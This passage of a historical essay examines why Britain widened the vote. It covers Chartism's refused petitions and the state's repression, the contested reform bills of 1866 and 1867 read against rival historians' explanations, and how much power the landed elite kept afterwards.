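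Basu and colleagues conclude that the war had made it more dangerous to deny men the vote, because a government that did so now risked unrest at home and defeat abroad. But the two risks support different theories. Workers went on strike in the spring of 1917, revolution had broken out in Russia, and strikes in Germany led the Kaiser to promise democratic elections in Prussia after the war. Members may have voted for reform because they were afraid, whatever they thought soldiers deserved. Fear of these events cannot explain the original proposal, though, because the conference had reported in January, before the revolution and the strikes. Some Conservatives may also have been following their own ministers, since the party was by then part of a coalition government.

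The statistics cannot separate these motives, but they show that members' views on the franchise were less fixed than their earlier votes suggested, and that the war could change those views within three years.

### Taxes on the rich

Governments could offer their soldiers other things besides the vote. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments also compensated soldiers by taxing the rich. As Ingesson and colleagues summarise the argument, taxes on high incomes rose so much after the mass wars of the twentieth century on the grounds that the rich should pay more because the poor had risked their lives.

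Basu and colleagues object that the compensation came after the war. This raises the commitment problem again, because a government that promised such taxes only to make men fight had no reason to keep its word once they had fought.

The Act of 1918 suggests one answer, which is that soldiers did not have to rely on a promise about taxes if they could help to choose the next Parliament. The Act became law in February, nine months before the fighting ended, so the men who had fought could vote ministers out of office by the time ministers had to decide who would pay for the war. This timing conflicts with Ticchi and Vindigni's assumption that a government cannot change the constitution during a war.

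The wider vote may have made the compensation possible, but it also makes the compensation argument harder to test. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect a poorer electorate to tax the rich more heavily even without a war. Voters may also have thought such taxes fair after so many deaths, in which case the government would have raised taxes on the rich without having promised anything. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to compare countries that widened the vote without fighting a mass war with countries that fought one when most men could already vote.

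## Chartism, 1838 to 1848: a mass demand refused

Most of the evidence so far comes from years in which Parliament widened the vote. An explanation that fits those years may still be wrong if the causes it names were also present when Parliament refused. Between 1838 and 1848, Chartism, the largest working-class movement Britain had yet seen, asked for the vote three times. Parliament conceded nothing, although some Chartists also went on strike or took up arms.

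### Who the Chartists were

The movement took its name from the People's Charter of 1838, most of which was a draft Act of Parliament. The Charter had six points: a vote for every man, a secret ballot, a general election every year, constituencies of equal size, pay for members of Parliament, and an end to the rule that members had to own property.

Chase (2019), in *What Did Chartism Petition For?*, counts almost a thousand places that helped collect signatures in 1839. Weavers, shoemakers, carpenters and other tradesmen made up much of the movement, though some of its leaders were better off. Robert Philp, a draper's son, and Peter McDouall, a surgeon, wrote the 1842 petition. Women and some children signed and canvassed, although the Charter asked for the vote only for men. Canvassers went door to door. At Tavistock in Devon, where 247 men could vote in 1832, they collected 1,366 names.

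Few Chartists expected Parliament to agree. They petitioned partly because the law restricted political meetings but protected those held to organise a petition, and partly because canvassing brought in recruits. Feargus O'Connor, their most popular leader, told them in 1839 that "a million of petitions would not dislodge a single troop of dragoons".

The Chartists never settled what they would do after a refusal, but many of their plans involved withholding cooperation, in effect adopting the claim about dependence as a strategy. Some proposed a "sacred month", a general strike. Philp and McDouall wrote that "where representation is denied, taxation ought to be resisted". In 1848 the carriage built for the petition bore the slogan "No Vote, No Muskets", a reference to compulsory militia service.

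### The petitions and the votes

The table gives the number of signatures on each petition and the main Commons vote that followed. The figures for 1839 come from UK Parliament's *1839 Chartist Petition*, and those for 1842 from History of Parliament's *The 1842 Chartist petition* (2018) and UK Parliament's *1842 and 1848 Chartist Petitions*.

| Petition | Signatures | Motion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
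| 1839 | 1,280,000 | To consider the petition | 46 | 235 |
| 1842 | 3,315,752 | To hear the petitioners in the House | 49 | 287 |
| 1848 | 5,706,000 claimed; 1,975,496 counted | O'Connor's motion for the Charter, July 1849 | 13 | 222 |

The 1842 petition had two million more signatures than the 1839 petition and won three more votes in the Commons, though the 1841 election had also made the House more Conservative. The number of signers in 1842 equalled about a third of the adult population, but some were under twenty-one.

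The Whig Thomas Macaulay explained his refusal in the 1842 debate. According to Hansard, he had voted for the secret ballot, wanted to abolish the property qualification for members and would have accepted shorter parliaments. But he thought universal suffrage "utterly incompatible with the very existence of civilisation", because a majority without property would confiscate it. He pointed to the petition's complaints about the national debt and about "monopolies" of land and machinery. The speech is good evidence that some members shared Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption about what poor voters would do.

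In 1841 a fourth Chartist petition, with about 68,000 more signatures than the 1839 one, asked for a pardon for three men convicted of treason. The Commons had not changed since the 1839 vote, yet this petition failed only on the Speaker's casting vote, according to *The great Chartist petitions of 1839 to 1848*. The tie does not show how many members attended, but members were evidently much more willing to consider a pardon than to share power.

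The 1848 petition damaged the movement. O'Connor, by then a member of Parliament, claimed 5.7 million names, and three days later a committee reported fewer than 2 million. Hansard's *The Chartist Petition* records that the committee found whole sheets signed in one handwriting, false names such as "Pug Nose" and "No Cheese", and several signatures in the Duke of Wellington's name.

O'Connor reasonably objected that thirteen clerks could not have counted so many names in seventeen hours. Even with the help of the official who usually did the counting, each person would have had to count more than two names a second. They may have counted sheets and multiplied, but then the total depends on how full the sheets were. The petition also weighed 5¾ hundredweight, almost as much as the 1842 petition. If the paper was similar and filled to the same extent, it held about 3.2 million names. This estimate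 is rough and doesn't show how many names were genuine, but Chase also thinks that people at the time and later historians exaggerated the petition's faults.

### Newport, the strikes and Kennington Common

In November 1839, four months after the first refusal, several thousand miners and ironworkers marched on Newport in South Wales. One of their leaders was John Frost, a draper and former mayor of the town. A small party of soldiers fired on the marchers from a hotel and killed about twenty. A court sentenced Frost, Zephaniah Williams and William Jones to death for high treason, but the government reduced the sentence to transportation for life to a penal colony in Australia. The petitioners of 1841 asked for the three men to be pardoned.

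The strikes of 1842 began over wages during a severe slump. Delegates then met in Manchester and tried, with some success, to turn them into a strike for the Charter, according to the historian F. C. Mather, quoted in *Sources for Chartism* (2007). Placards called for a run on the banks, as they had in London during the crisis of 1832. Crowds fought soldiers at Preston and Blackburn, in the Potteries and in Yorkshire. The government sent troops and arrested the leaders, and the strikes petered out by late September. Many strikers had only wanted their wages restored, so fewer people were fighting for the vote than were on strike.

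By the spring of 1848, revolution had broken out in Paris, Vienna and Berlin. The Chartists moved the date for presenting their third petition forward by more than a month, which left less time to collect signatures. They planned to march with it to Parliament on 10 April from Kennington Common, in south London. In the days before, their Convention debated what to do if police or soldiers attacked. Past Tense's *10th April 1848* (2018) describes a proposal by Ernest Jones that other towns hold demonstrations on the same day, to keep troops there from leaving for London.

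The meeting was peaceful. O'Connor put the crowd at half a million. J. G. Smyth, a member of Parliament who watched it, thought there were at most 15,000 and said the common could not have held more than 90,000. Smyth opposed the Chartists, but if he was even roughly right about how many people the common could hold, O'Connor's figure was impossible. The police would not let the procession cross the Thames, so a few delegates took the petition to Parliament in cabs.

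### How the state kept control

Jones's proposal was sensible because a government with few police could now use the railway to move the same regiment from one disturbance to another. Allingham's *Departure of Troops by the London and Birmingham Railway, Sunday Morning* reproduces an 1842 picture from the *Illustrated London News* of soldiers boarding a train on their way to Manchester. By 1848 the government could also send orders along 1,800 miles of telegraph, which the Chartists did not use, according to The Peel Web, a history site that summarises Mather's research.

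London also lent 647 police constables to other parts of the country in 1838 alone, as *Policing the Chartists* recounts. Ministers were more cautious about using the Yeomanry, the part-time cavalry that had charged the crowd at Peterloo. *Aspects of Chartism* (2007) attributes this caution to a fear of creating martyrs.

The courts removed leaders after each wave of protest. McDouall spent a year in prison after riots in Birmingham in 1839. In April 1848 the government introduced what became the Treason Felony Act, which Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 14 April 1848* lists as the Crown and Government Security Bill. The Act made transportation for life, rather than death, the penalty for plotting to depose the Queen or to intimidate Parliament by force, so a jury unwilling to hang a man might still convict him. That autumn a court sentenced William Cuffay, a London tailor and Chartist, to transportation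 for life under the Act.

Much of this depended on people the government did not command. Private companies owned the railways and the telegraph. Railway managers, many of them retired army officers, offered their stations as barracks, and railway workers often served as special constables, civilians sworn in temporarily to help the police. *Policing the Chartists* gives a figure of up to 85,000 special constables for 1848, while Jason-Lloyd's *Special Constabulary* gives 170,000 for central London. Even the lower figure is several times Smyth's estimate of the crowd.

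Sir Robert Inglis, a Conservative, told the Commons three days after the meeting that Londoners had done more than the army to keep the peace. Much larger armies, he said, had just failed in Paris, Berlin and Vienna. He was flattering the public, and he admitted that the troops nearby had had some influence, but the comparison is fair, because the continental governments had fewer citizens willing to support them.

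These years provide some of the best British evidence for the looser claim about supremacy. The railways and telegraphs of the leading industrial country made repression easier, and Parliament conceded nothing. But the government could use the railways and telegraphs only because managers, clerks and shopkeepers cooperated. It depended on the population as a whole, but on some groups more than others, and the Chartists could not withhold enough cooperation to offset what others provided.

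### Whether the threat was credible

Critics of the threat-of-revolution theory can point out that Chartism won no one the vote, despite millions of supporters, a rising and a mass strike. The theory is wrong if it means that a movement's size and anger are enough to force reform, because Parliament would then have given way by 1842.

Its defenders argue more narrowly that rulers share power only when they face a threat that could succeed. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* makes this argument and notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all reformed after the revolutions of 1848. On this view, Britain refused reform that year because its rulers were safe. Lizzeri and Persico quote the historian Peter Wende, who writes that historians more or less agree that a British revolution had no chance in 1848. Prince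 Albert wrote the day after the Kennington meeting, "We had our revolution yesterday, and it ended in smoke."

This may well be true, but Wende and Albert both knew how the day had ended. If we judge whether a threat was credible by whether reform followed, no event could contradict the theory. Defenders of the theory need a measure of the danger that does not depend on what Parliament did next.

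Aidt and Jensen used revolutions abroad as an independent measure of the threat of revolution when they tested the theory across Europe. By that measure, Britain should have been unusually likely to reform in the spring of 1848, but it did not. One exception does not overturn an average across many countries, but the best independent measure available gives the wrong prediction in this case, unless being an island, or having reformed already, made foreign revolutions less alarming.

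Ministers' own behaviour is harder to use as evidence. They swore in so many constables that they were plainly worried, but the constables also made an uprising less likely to succeed. Bond yields might be better evidence. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that yields fell after the government repressed the Chartists, which suggests that investors had taken the movement somewhat seriously. A fair test would compare the rise in yields before each confrontation with the rise in 1832. If investors were as frightened in 1842 or 1848 as they had been in 1832, the narrower theory would be hard to defend.

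Researchers could also ask whether MPs from the districts with the most Chartist unrest were more willing to hear the petitioners in 1842, much as Aidt and Franck did with the riots of 1830 and 1831. They would need to be careful, because Saiegh argues in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* that Aidt and Franck's larger estimates come from treating the effect of riots as uniform, when it varied between places and was not linear.

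A second defence concerns the middle class. *Chartism in 1848* (2014) summarises the usual account, in which Britain's turning point came in 1832, and middle-class men who had gained the vote and some welcome legislation stayed loyal when their counterparts on the Continent did not. This fits the version of the theory in which the elite makes concessions to the strongest of the groups with claims on it.

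The theory can also be tested, because shopkeepers and employers visibly took sides before Parliament decided. Thomas Attwood had led the Birmingham Political Union in the crisis of 1832 and presented the first Chartist petition. In 1839, according to Hansard, he warned the Commons that in a conflict the middle classes would "throw themselves into the ranks of the working classes". In 1848 a great many of them served as special constables instead. Parliament gave way in 1832, when the two classes acted together, and refused in 1848, when they were divided. This is what the theory predicts, though two cases are not many.

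It is less certain that the 1832 Act caused the separation. Attwood's Birmingham colleagues, who drafted the 1839 petition, counted "the master" among the people and wanted him to earn a proper return on his capital. Three years later, Philp and McDouall attacked monopolies of machinery and land. An employer who read both texts had a reason to change sides whether or not he could vote. The repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 also gave many manufacturers what they most wanted from Parliament. To separate these causes, historians could compare men in houses worth just over the £10 voting threshold with men in houses worth just under it. If the vote had won their loyalty, the first group should have been noticeably readier to serve as special constables.

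This defence is harder to apply to the Act of 1867, because by then the middle class had been voting for thirty-five years and had no obvious need to join the working men.

### What became of the six points

Chartism could not have frightened anyone by the time of the later Acts. O'Connor tried again in 1849 with many local petitions instead of one large one, but they gathered only 53,816 names in total. A similar attempt in 1852 gathered 11,834. If the movement helped bring about those Acts, it did so after the danger had passed, when the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model has no reason to concede anything.

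Chartism may have helped to widen the vote in less direct ways. In the July 1849 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, O'Connor said he was glad to hear the prime minister, Lord John Russell, promise "timely and necessary concessions" when the proper time came. Russell's government introduced a modest reform bill in 1852, but it failed. Many former Chartists turned to trade unions and co-operative shops, which Gladstone cited in 1864 as part of the proof that working men were fit to vote. Others worked with middle-class Liberals. When Oldham petitioned in the 1850s for a pardon for the Newport leaders, twelve town councillors signed, including the town's biggest employer. It is hard to judge how much any of this mattered, since unions and co-operatives would have grown without the Charter, but Chartism seems more likely to have helped through persuasion and alliance than through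 fear.

Five of the six points eventually became law. Parliament abolished the property qualification for members in 1858 and introduced the secret ballot in 1872. It made constituencies roughly equal in 1885, began to pay members in 1911 and gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918. It never agreed to annual elections, though in 1911 it cut the maximum time between general elections from seven years to five.

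## The reform bills of 1866 and 1867: rival explanations of one event

In June 1866 the House of Commons brought down a Liberal government over a bill that would have given the vote to about 400,000 more men in England and Wales. Thirteen months later it passed a Conservative bill that admitted more than twice as many. There had been no general election in between, so almost all the members were the same. Moser and Reeves count 360 Liberals and 298 Conservatives elected in 1865, so the Conservative government could win a vote only if some Liberals supported it or stayed away.

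Three historians writing in the 1960s explained the reform bills of 1866 and 1867 differently. Maurice Cowling pointed to parliamentary tactics, Gertrude Himmelfarb to the Conservatives' confidence in the people, and Royden Harrison to pressure from the working class. Their accounts resemble the general explanations from party interest, belief and fear, but here each has to explain the same few months of events.

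### How the Liberal bill failed

Lord Palmerston, the Liberal prime minister, saw no pressing need for reform, and it made no progress until he died in October 1865. His successor, Earl Russell, sat in the Lords, so Gladstone introduced the new government's bill in the Commons on 12 March 1866. According to Carlisle's *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, the bill would have lowered the borough qualification from a rental value of £10 a year to £7. It would also have given the vote to lodgers with rooms worth £10 a year and to men with £50 in a savings bank.

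Gladstone chose a £7 line to keep working men just short of a majority in the boroughs. According to government figures, which Robert Lowe repeated in a speech recorded in Hansard, a £7 line would produce 330,000 working-class voters and 360,000 others. A £6 line would have produced 428,000 working-class voters and 362,000 others.

Lowe was one of several Liberals who opposed the bill. John Bright, the radical member for Birmingham, compared these rebels to the malcontents who joined David in the biblical cave of Adullam, and they became known as the Adullamites. The Spectator reported that Bright teased one of them, Edward Horsman, for inviting everyone who was distressed or discontented into his cave.

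One of them, Earl Grosvenor, moved that the House should not discuss the franchise until it had seen the government's plan for redistributing seats. The request was reasonable, since a member for a small borough could not tell whether his seat would survive. The motion also allowed members to vote against the bill while claiming to favour reform. After eight nights of debate the government won by 318 votes to 313. By The Spectator's count, thirty-four Liberals voted against the government and one Conservative voted for it.

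The government lost in June on a more technical point. Lord Dunkellin, another Liberal, proposed to define the qualification by a house's rateable value instead of its rental value. Parishes calculated rateable value by deducting an allowance for repairs and insurance from the rental value, and the allowance varied. In Exeter, rateable values ranged from 15 to 50 percent below rental values. Carlisle reports that the change would have excluded about 60,000 of the men Gladstone hoped to admit. But the amendment named no figure, and The Spectator thought members saw it as a safe way to protect themselves from angry constituents. The amendment passed by 315 votes to 304, and the government resigned.

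### Lowe's case and the replies

Lowe argued that the vote was a means of getting good government and that nobody had a right to it for its own sake. Gladstone had said that working men were taxpayers, fathers and fellow Christians. In his speech on the seventh night of the April debate, recorded in Hansard, Lowe pointed out that this was also true of millions of people whom the bill would still exclude. Gladstone was defending a £7 franchise with arguments for universal suffrage. This was a strong objection, and Gladstone never really explained why his principle should stop at £7.

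Lowe expected the harm to come in two stages. He thought the poorest existing voters were already the worst, so bribery and disorder would increase first. He asked members where in their constituencies they found "venality", "ignorance" and "drunkenness", and whether they looked for them at the top or the bottom. Later, working men would realise they had a majority and use it for themselves. Their trade unions already had leaders and discipline. Lowe read out a masons' rule that fined men for working faster than their fellows, and said unions lacked only the parliamentary vote.

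He also predicted more wars, because he thought poor men reacted generously to injustice abroad without weighing the consequences. He expected a return to tariffs, which voters in Canada, Victoria and the United States had supported. He called the result "the government of the rich by the poor".

He proposed instead that working men qualify by renting better houses. He said some glassworkers in Sunderland earned £4 or £5 a week yet lived in houses worth less than £10 a year. But he also argued that a £7 threshold would not last, because rising rents would soon push cheaper houses above it. Rising rents would have had the same effect at £10, only more slowly, so this was an objection to the speed of change.

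Lowe thought nothing was forcing Parliament to act. Carlisle quotes him warning that the country, at the height of its wealth, was about to destroy its own institutions "Uncoerced by any external force". He meant this as a reproach, but he was describing reform by a state with no serious rival. Gladstone drew a different conclusion from British power, telling the House that the people's attachment to the throne and the laws did more for the country's safety than "fleets and armies".

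Gladstone answered Lowe's picture of the poor by citing the patience of the Lancashire cotton workers, as he had in 1864. He also appealed to the Conservatives' own interests. In his closing speech, printed in Hansard, he told them "You cannot fight against the future" and reminded them that their resistance to one reform after another had kept the Liberals in government for at least five of every six years since 1832. He said the Conservatives could become strong only by showing political trust in the people.

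Bright disputed the government's count of existing working-class voters. In one borough, he lowered their share from the official 29 percent to 11 percent by excluding beer sellers, cart owners and tradesmen with assistants. Mill, by then a member for Westminster, argued that even if working men made up 26 percent of borough voters nationally, as the government claimed, they might have only the right to be "everywhere outvoted". He added that if Parliament ought to represent classes, as Conservatives believed, it should represent this one too. Lowe answered by quoting Mill's rule that voters must be literate and able to do arithmetic, and asked how he knew that £7 householders met it. Mill called out "Hear, hear!" at the quotation, but the bill he supported contained no such test.

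### Hyde Park and the Conservative bill

The Conservatives took office under Lord Derby, with Disraeli leading in the Commons. On 23 July 1866 the Reform League, a largely working-class organisation, led a crowd to Hyde Park for a meeting that the government had forbidden. The crowd broke down the railings, and disorder continued for three days. According to Carlisle, as many as 200,000 people may have been outside the park, and accounts of the damage range from some trampled flowers to one death and many injuries. Over 100,000 people attended meetings in Manchester and in Glasgow that autumn, with very little trouble.

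In February 1867 Disraeli tried to delay by proposing general resolutions, then offered a bill with a minimum rating value of £6, which he soon abandoned. On 18 March he introduced a bill with no minimum value in the boroughs. A householder could vote if he had lived there for two years and paid his rates in person. To balance this, Disraeli proposed extra franchises for graduates, professional men and savers, and a second vote for householders who paid at least 20 shillings a year in direct taxes. He estimated that the household clause would admit 237,000 men and that the other provisions would create 305,000 votes. Three cabinet ministers, including Viscount Cranborne, had already resigned over the plan.

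Requiring a man to pay his rates in person excluded compounders, whose landlords paid for them, from the vote. Gladstone proposed an amendment that would have let a man vote whether he or his landlord paid, as a first step towards a fixed £5 threshold. Hansard records that on 12 April Disraeli pressed for a decision that night, before the Easter recess. Disraeli won by 310 votes to 289 because enough Liberals deserted Gladstone.

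The Reform League called another meeting in Hyde Park for 6 May. The home secretary, Spencer Walpole, issued a notice against it, and the government assembled police, troops and special constables. The League met anyway, and nobody tried to stop it. Walpole gave up his post that month. A few days after the meeting, the Commons discussed compounders, and Hansard records one member's estimate that the bill affected 476,593 of them in houses below £10.

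On 17 May Grosvenor Hodgkinson, a little-known Liberal, proposed to abolish compounding in the boroughs, so that every householder there would pay his own rates and qualify. Gladstone supported him and gave up the idea of a fixed line to reach a settlement. Disraeli then accepted the amendment in a thinly attended House, without consulting the cabinet. On paper this one change added about half a million voters. Between March and July the House also cut the residence requirement to one year, and the bill lost the extra franchises and most of the double votes.

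Mill asked the House on 20 May to replace the word "man" in the bill with "person". This would have given the vote to women who met the same conditions as men. He lost, but 73 members voted for the change.

At the bill's third reading on 15 July, Cranborne called its history a "political betrayal which has no parallel in our Parliamentary annals". He said Conservative ministers had introduced a bill full of precautions and dropped every one at their opponents' demand. The Commons then passed the bill without a division. The Lords amended details but, according to Hansard, challenged none of its principles. It became law on 15 August.

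| Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 1866 | Grosvenor's demand to see the redistribution plan first | Rejected, 318 to 313 |
| 18 June 1866 | Dunkellin's amendment on rateable value | Carried, 315 to 304 |
| 12 April 1867 | Gladstone's amendment on compounders | Rejected, 310 to 289 |
| 17 May 1867 | Hodgkinson's amendment abolishing compounding | Accepted without a division |
| 20 May 1867 | Mill's amendment for women | Rejected, 196 to 73 |
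| 15 July 1867 | Third reading of the Conservative bill | Passed without a division |

### Cowling: tactics in the Commons

Cowling based *1867: Disraeli, Gladstone and Revolution* (1967) largely on politicians' private letters and diaries. In Cowling's account, Disraeli wanted to keep a minority government in office and prevent Gladstone from reuniting the Liberals. He could do both by defeating Gladstone's proposals and accepting those of Liberal backbenchers. Disraeli cared more about who controlled the bill than about how many men it gave the vote.

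The best evidence for this is that Disraeli treated Gladstone's attempt to admit compounders in April as a challenge to the government, but five weeks later accepted a more generous version from a backbencher, Hodgkinson. Disraeli could present Hodgkinson's amendment as consistent with the bill because every new voter would still pay rates, whereas Gladstone had just abandoned the fixed line he had fought for.

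Tactics explain less well why the parties were competing over reform at all. Disraeli and Gladstone had been rivals in the 1850s too, when every reform bill failed. A minority government could have tried to survive by doing nothing, but Disraeli's attempt at delay collapsed within weeks. Members of both parties wanted the question settled. Carlisle finds them complaining that they were "tired and sick" of it, and some feared that another failure would mean a dissolution and the expense of an election. The historian Robert Saunders, whose book is reviewed in Reviews in History's *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*, treats the Act as the end of a twenty-year debate in which both parties had proposed reforms, and that background made Disraeli's tactics possible.

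### Himmelfarb: Conservative confidence

Political scientists usually cite Himmelfarb for the view that the party leaders outbid each other, and Moser and Reeves quote her as writing that the leaders "forced up the price of reform". In *The Politics of Democracy* (1966) she also argued that Conservative beliefs made the larger reform acceptable to the party. Liberals judged people as individuals, so they worried about exactly who was fit to vote. Conservatives thought that rank, custom and deference held society together, and that adding voters would not disturb these.

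Some of what Disraeli said in 1867 fits this explanation well. He told the House that England was safe in its national character and traditions, and that the great body of the people had more sympathy with Conservative values than the skilled workers did. Others had the same idea earlier, including Lowe, who warned his fellow Liberals in March 1866 that many of the £7 voters would be Conservatives and would cost the party seats.

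But in April 1866 Disraeli had predicted that reform would fill the House with "a horde of selfish and obscure mediocrities". A defender of Himmelfarb could reply that Disraeli was attacking a bill for skilled workers, and that he trusted the poorer men below them. If so, it is hard to see why his own bill gave richer men a second vote. Carlisle also cites the historian K. Theodore Hoppen's view that Disraeli used redistribution to make Conservative votes count for more, a precaution that a party sure of the new voters would hardly have needed.

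Ordinary Conservatives do not seem to have been confident either. When Disraeli suggested in the Commons that his party had never changed its opinions, The Spectator reported shouts of derision from both sides and said that Conservatives felt the absurdity of their "political somersault". The Spectator was a Liberal paper, so its account may be slanted. But Charles Schreiber, a Conservative, opposed giving lodgers the vote even though he told the House in May that they would probably have a Conservative effect on elections. He thought enfranchising them would lead to manhood suffrage.

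Himmelfarb noted that the Conservatives won the election of 1874 and did well afterwards. Those results may show that confidence would have been justified, but not that the party had it in 1867. Letters from before March 1867, or party agents' reports on how poorer householders were likely to vote, would be better evidence. Her account is most useful for explaining why so few Conservatives followed Cranborne, since men who trusted in deference could tell themselves that the change was less dangerous than it looked.

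### Harrison: working-class pressure

Harrison argued in *Before the Socialists* (1965) that the working class had become strong enough that it was dangerous to exclude and respectable enough that it was safe to admit. He gave great weight to the meeting of 6 May 1867. The government had kept control of the Chartists' meeting on Kennington Common in 1848, but in 1867 it gathered a large force, publicly backed down and, less than two weeks later, conceded the vote to hundreds of thousands of working men.

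Middle-class reformers also joined the demonstrations in 1866, unlike in 1848, and Bright, a manufacturer, spoke at them. This alliance was closer to that of 1832, and it partly answers the objection that the middle class no longer had any reason to side with the workers.

Popular pressure better explains why a Conservative government took up reform than why it settled on these terms. Disraeli had proposed household suffrage in March, before the second Hyde Park meeting, and the League did not get the votes for all men that it wanted. The timing of Disraeli's move on 17 May suggests that pressure influenced him, but he also had good parliamentary reasons to act then.

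The crowds did not frighten investors much. Dasgupta and Ziblatt calculate that investors valued government bonds 8.7 percent lower at the height of the crisis than before it, about half the fall of 1832. They found no sharp shift in yields in the week of the Hyde Park riots, but they did find a sharp fall dated 17 May 1867, which they attribute to Hodgkinson's amendment. Their prices are weekly, though, so relief that the meeting of 6 May had ended peacefully could have contributed. The banking crisis of 1866 and the war between Prussia and Austria also make it hard to tell how much of the earlier rise in yields was due to reform.

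### What the votes and letters can settle

Moser and Reeves examined 60 divisions on reform, ten in 1866 and fifty in 1867. A member's party had a clear effect on his vote in all but three. Members for under-represented or fast-growing constituencies rarely voted differently from others, which fits Cowling's account best. This finding is weaker evidence against Harrison than it seems, because a crowd in central London could alarm a member for a quiet market town as much as a member for Leeds.

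Moser and Reeves also found no sign that Conservatives had moved closer to reformers between the two years. This seems to suggest that Conservatives had not changed their minds, but the method has a serious limitation. To compare the years, Moser and Reeves assumed that Lowe and Mill had kept the same positions, and placed everyone else relative to them. Yet the two disagreed about almost everything in the bills and still voted the same way on 32 of the 46 motions for which both were present. Members were often voting for or against a government. A Conservative who opposed a Liberal amendment in 1867 would look like an opponent of reform even if he was defending a bill that would give more people the vote than Gladstone's. The method also can't cover the two most important decisions, Hodgkinson's amendment and the third reading, because there is no division list for either.

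Their own explanation is that Parliament agreed more easily in 1867 because it was arguing about fewer things. They used a computer model to sort 2,645 speeches by subject, and found that the 1867 speeches concentrated on fewer aspects of reform than those of 1866. Lowe noticed something similar at the time, complaining, "We had statistics last year; this year we have souls above statistics". But the government's concessions may have narrowed the debate, since members had much less reason to argue about where to draw the money line once Disraeli had dropped it.

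The day after he accepted Hodgkinson's amendment, Disraeli explained in a private letter to his colleague Gathorne Hardy that it would "destroy the present agitation and extinguish Gladstone and Co." The second half of the sentence supports Cowling. The first half might support Harrison, but Disraeli had just told Hardy that Gladstone was about to take up the compounders' cause, so the agitation he meant may have been a Liberal campaign about rates. The best way to decide is to check whether ministers' other letters between 6 and 17 May were mainly about the crowds in the park, which would make Harrison's case much stronger, or about how Liberal members would vote, which would do the same for Cowling's.

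## How much power the landed elite kept, and what the secret ballot changed

Working men made up most of the voters in English boroughs at the general election of 1868, but none won a seat. The first two working men in the Commons, both miners, were elected in 1874. Members were still unpaid, and the families that had sent sons to Parliament before 1832 went on doing so. If those families also went on making the decisions, the Reform Acts gave more people a vote but little real say in who governed, and Britain is a poor counterexample to the claim about supremacy.

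### Landowners in Parliament and the cabinet

Grey's ministry, which passed the first Reform Act, was very aristocratic. Nine of its thirteen cabinet ministers sat in the Lords, and the four in the Commons included an earl's heir, an Irish viscount and a baronet. In the following decades, prime ministers divided cabinet posts fairly evenly between the two Houses, and many ministers in the Commons were close relatives of peers.

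Family ties give a rough measure of the landed elite's hold on the Commons as a whole. *Political Dynasties in the UK House of Commons* (Van Coppenolle, 2017) traces relatives among all members elected since 1832. At the start of that period, almost half had a relative who later followed them into the House. The proportion fell during the century, but was always higher among cabinet ministers than among ordinary members, even leaving out ministers who sat in the Lords. Of the members elected in 1880, 43 percent of Conservatives and 37 percent of Liberals had a relative who had sat before them (Van Coppenolle, 2024, *Unbreakable Legacies?*). Brewers and bankers had relatives in Parliament too, so these figures do not measure landed wealth directly. Historians usually date the end of the landowners' majority in the Commons to about 1885.

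In 1872 the Earl of Derby asked for an official count of landowners, hoping to refute radicals who said that a small class owned the country. The returns, published in the mid-1870s and later corrected by John Bateman, an Essex squire, suggested that fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom.

Owning land brought influence over votes. The 1832 Act had probably strengthened landlords in the counties, because an amendment by the Tory Marquess of Chandos gave the vote to tenants who paid £50 a year in rent and whom their landlords could remove at will. Some small boroughs also kept their patrons. Robert Lowe, who had warned the Commons in 1866 against government by the poor, sat for Calne in Wiltshire, where Lord Lansdowne in effect chose the MP.

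Murkens argues in *Unintended Democracy* that the Acts of 1832 and 1867 had the anti-democratic purpose of restoring and stabilising the ruling class's authority. They served that purpose well, judging by who held office over the next few decades.

### Whether new voters removed old families

Laski (1928), in *The Personnel of the English Cabinet, 1801–1924*, studied the social origins of ministers and concluded that the wider vote had done little to displace the aristocracy. But a list of ministers cannot show whether aristocrats would have lost power faster or kept more of it without reform.

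Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle (2014), in *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy*, tested Laski's claim by comparing constituencies, since the 1867 Act enlarged the electorate far more in some than in others. If the new voters disliked aristocratic members, the places that gained most voters should have become less likely to elect them, after allowing for existing differences between constituencies. Berlinski and colleagues found no such effect on the backgrounds of members or on the make-up of the cabinet. Van Coppenolle's doctoral thesis, *Political dynasties and elections* (2014), reports the same result for the Third Reform Act as well as the Second.

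This is good evidence that, in the places with the most new voters, those voters did not reject aristocrats. It cannot rule out a change that happened everywhere at once, such as party leaders choosing fewer lords' sons for safe seats. Voters could also choose only between men who could afford to stand, and in 1868 they still had to vote in public. In a 2024 study, Van Coppenolle describes the earlier finding as showing that a wider franchise was necessary but not sufficient for the decline of political families. That goes too far, because finding no effect does not show that a wider franchise was necessary.

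The 2024 study did find that one reform, the 1885 merger of small boroughs into the counties, weakened political families. Boroughs just below the limit of 15,000 people were much like those just above it, so any sharp difference between their members afterwards probably came from the merger. Members whose boroughs narrowly survived were about 26 percentage points more likely to have a relative enter the Commons later. The plausible range is wide, from 10 to 70 points, and the estimate applies only to seats near the limit. Still, 26 points is a large difference, because only a third of all the members studied had a relative who followed them.

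In the decades after a member lost his borough, fewer of his sons and nephews took up seats, though he was not noticeably more likely to retire or lose the next election himself. Van Coppenolle argues that a family's local connections helped less once its borough was part of a larger constituency, with many voters who did not know the family. Members whose boroughs were just above the limit kept far more of their old voters together.

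In her 2017 study, she compared members who narrowly won their first attempt at re-election with members who narrowly lost. The winners served longer, but their relatives were no more likely to follow them into the Commons. In the United States, a longer career did help to found a dynasty. A British family seems to have gained little from a member's extra years in the House but much from its hold on a particular place. Redrawing the constituencies therefore did more to weaken hereditary politics than adding voters did.

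### The veto of the House of Lords

In 1884 Gladstone intended to widen the franchise first and redraw constituencies later, but in July Conservative peers blocked his bill to obtain a redistribution of seats. The party leaders then negotiated, and by November they had agreed on a redistribution that weakened hereditary claims in the House of Commons. Sir Charles Dilke, a Liberal, and Lord Salisbury, who led the Conservatives in the Lords, both wanted to abolish more small boroughs than some of Gladstone's colleagues would accept.

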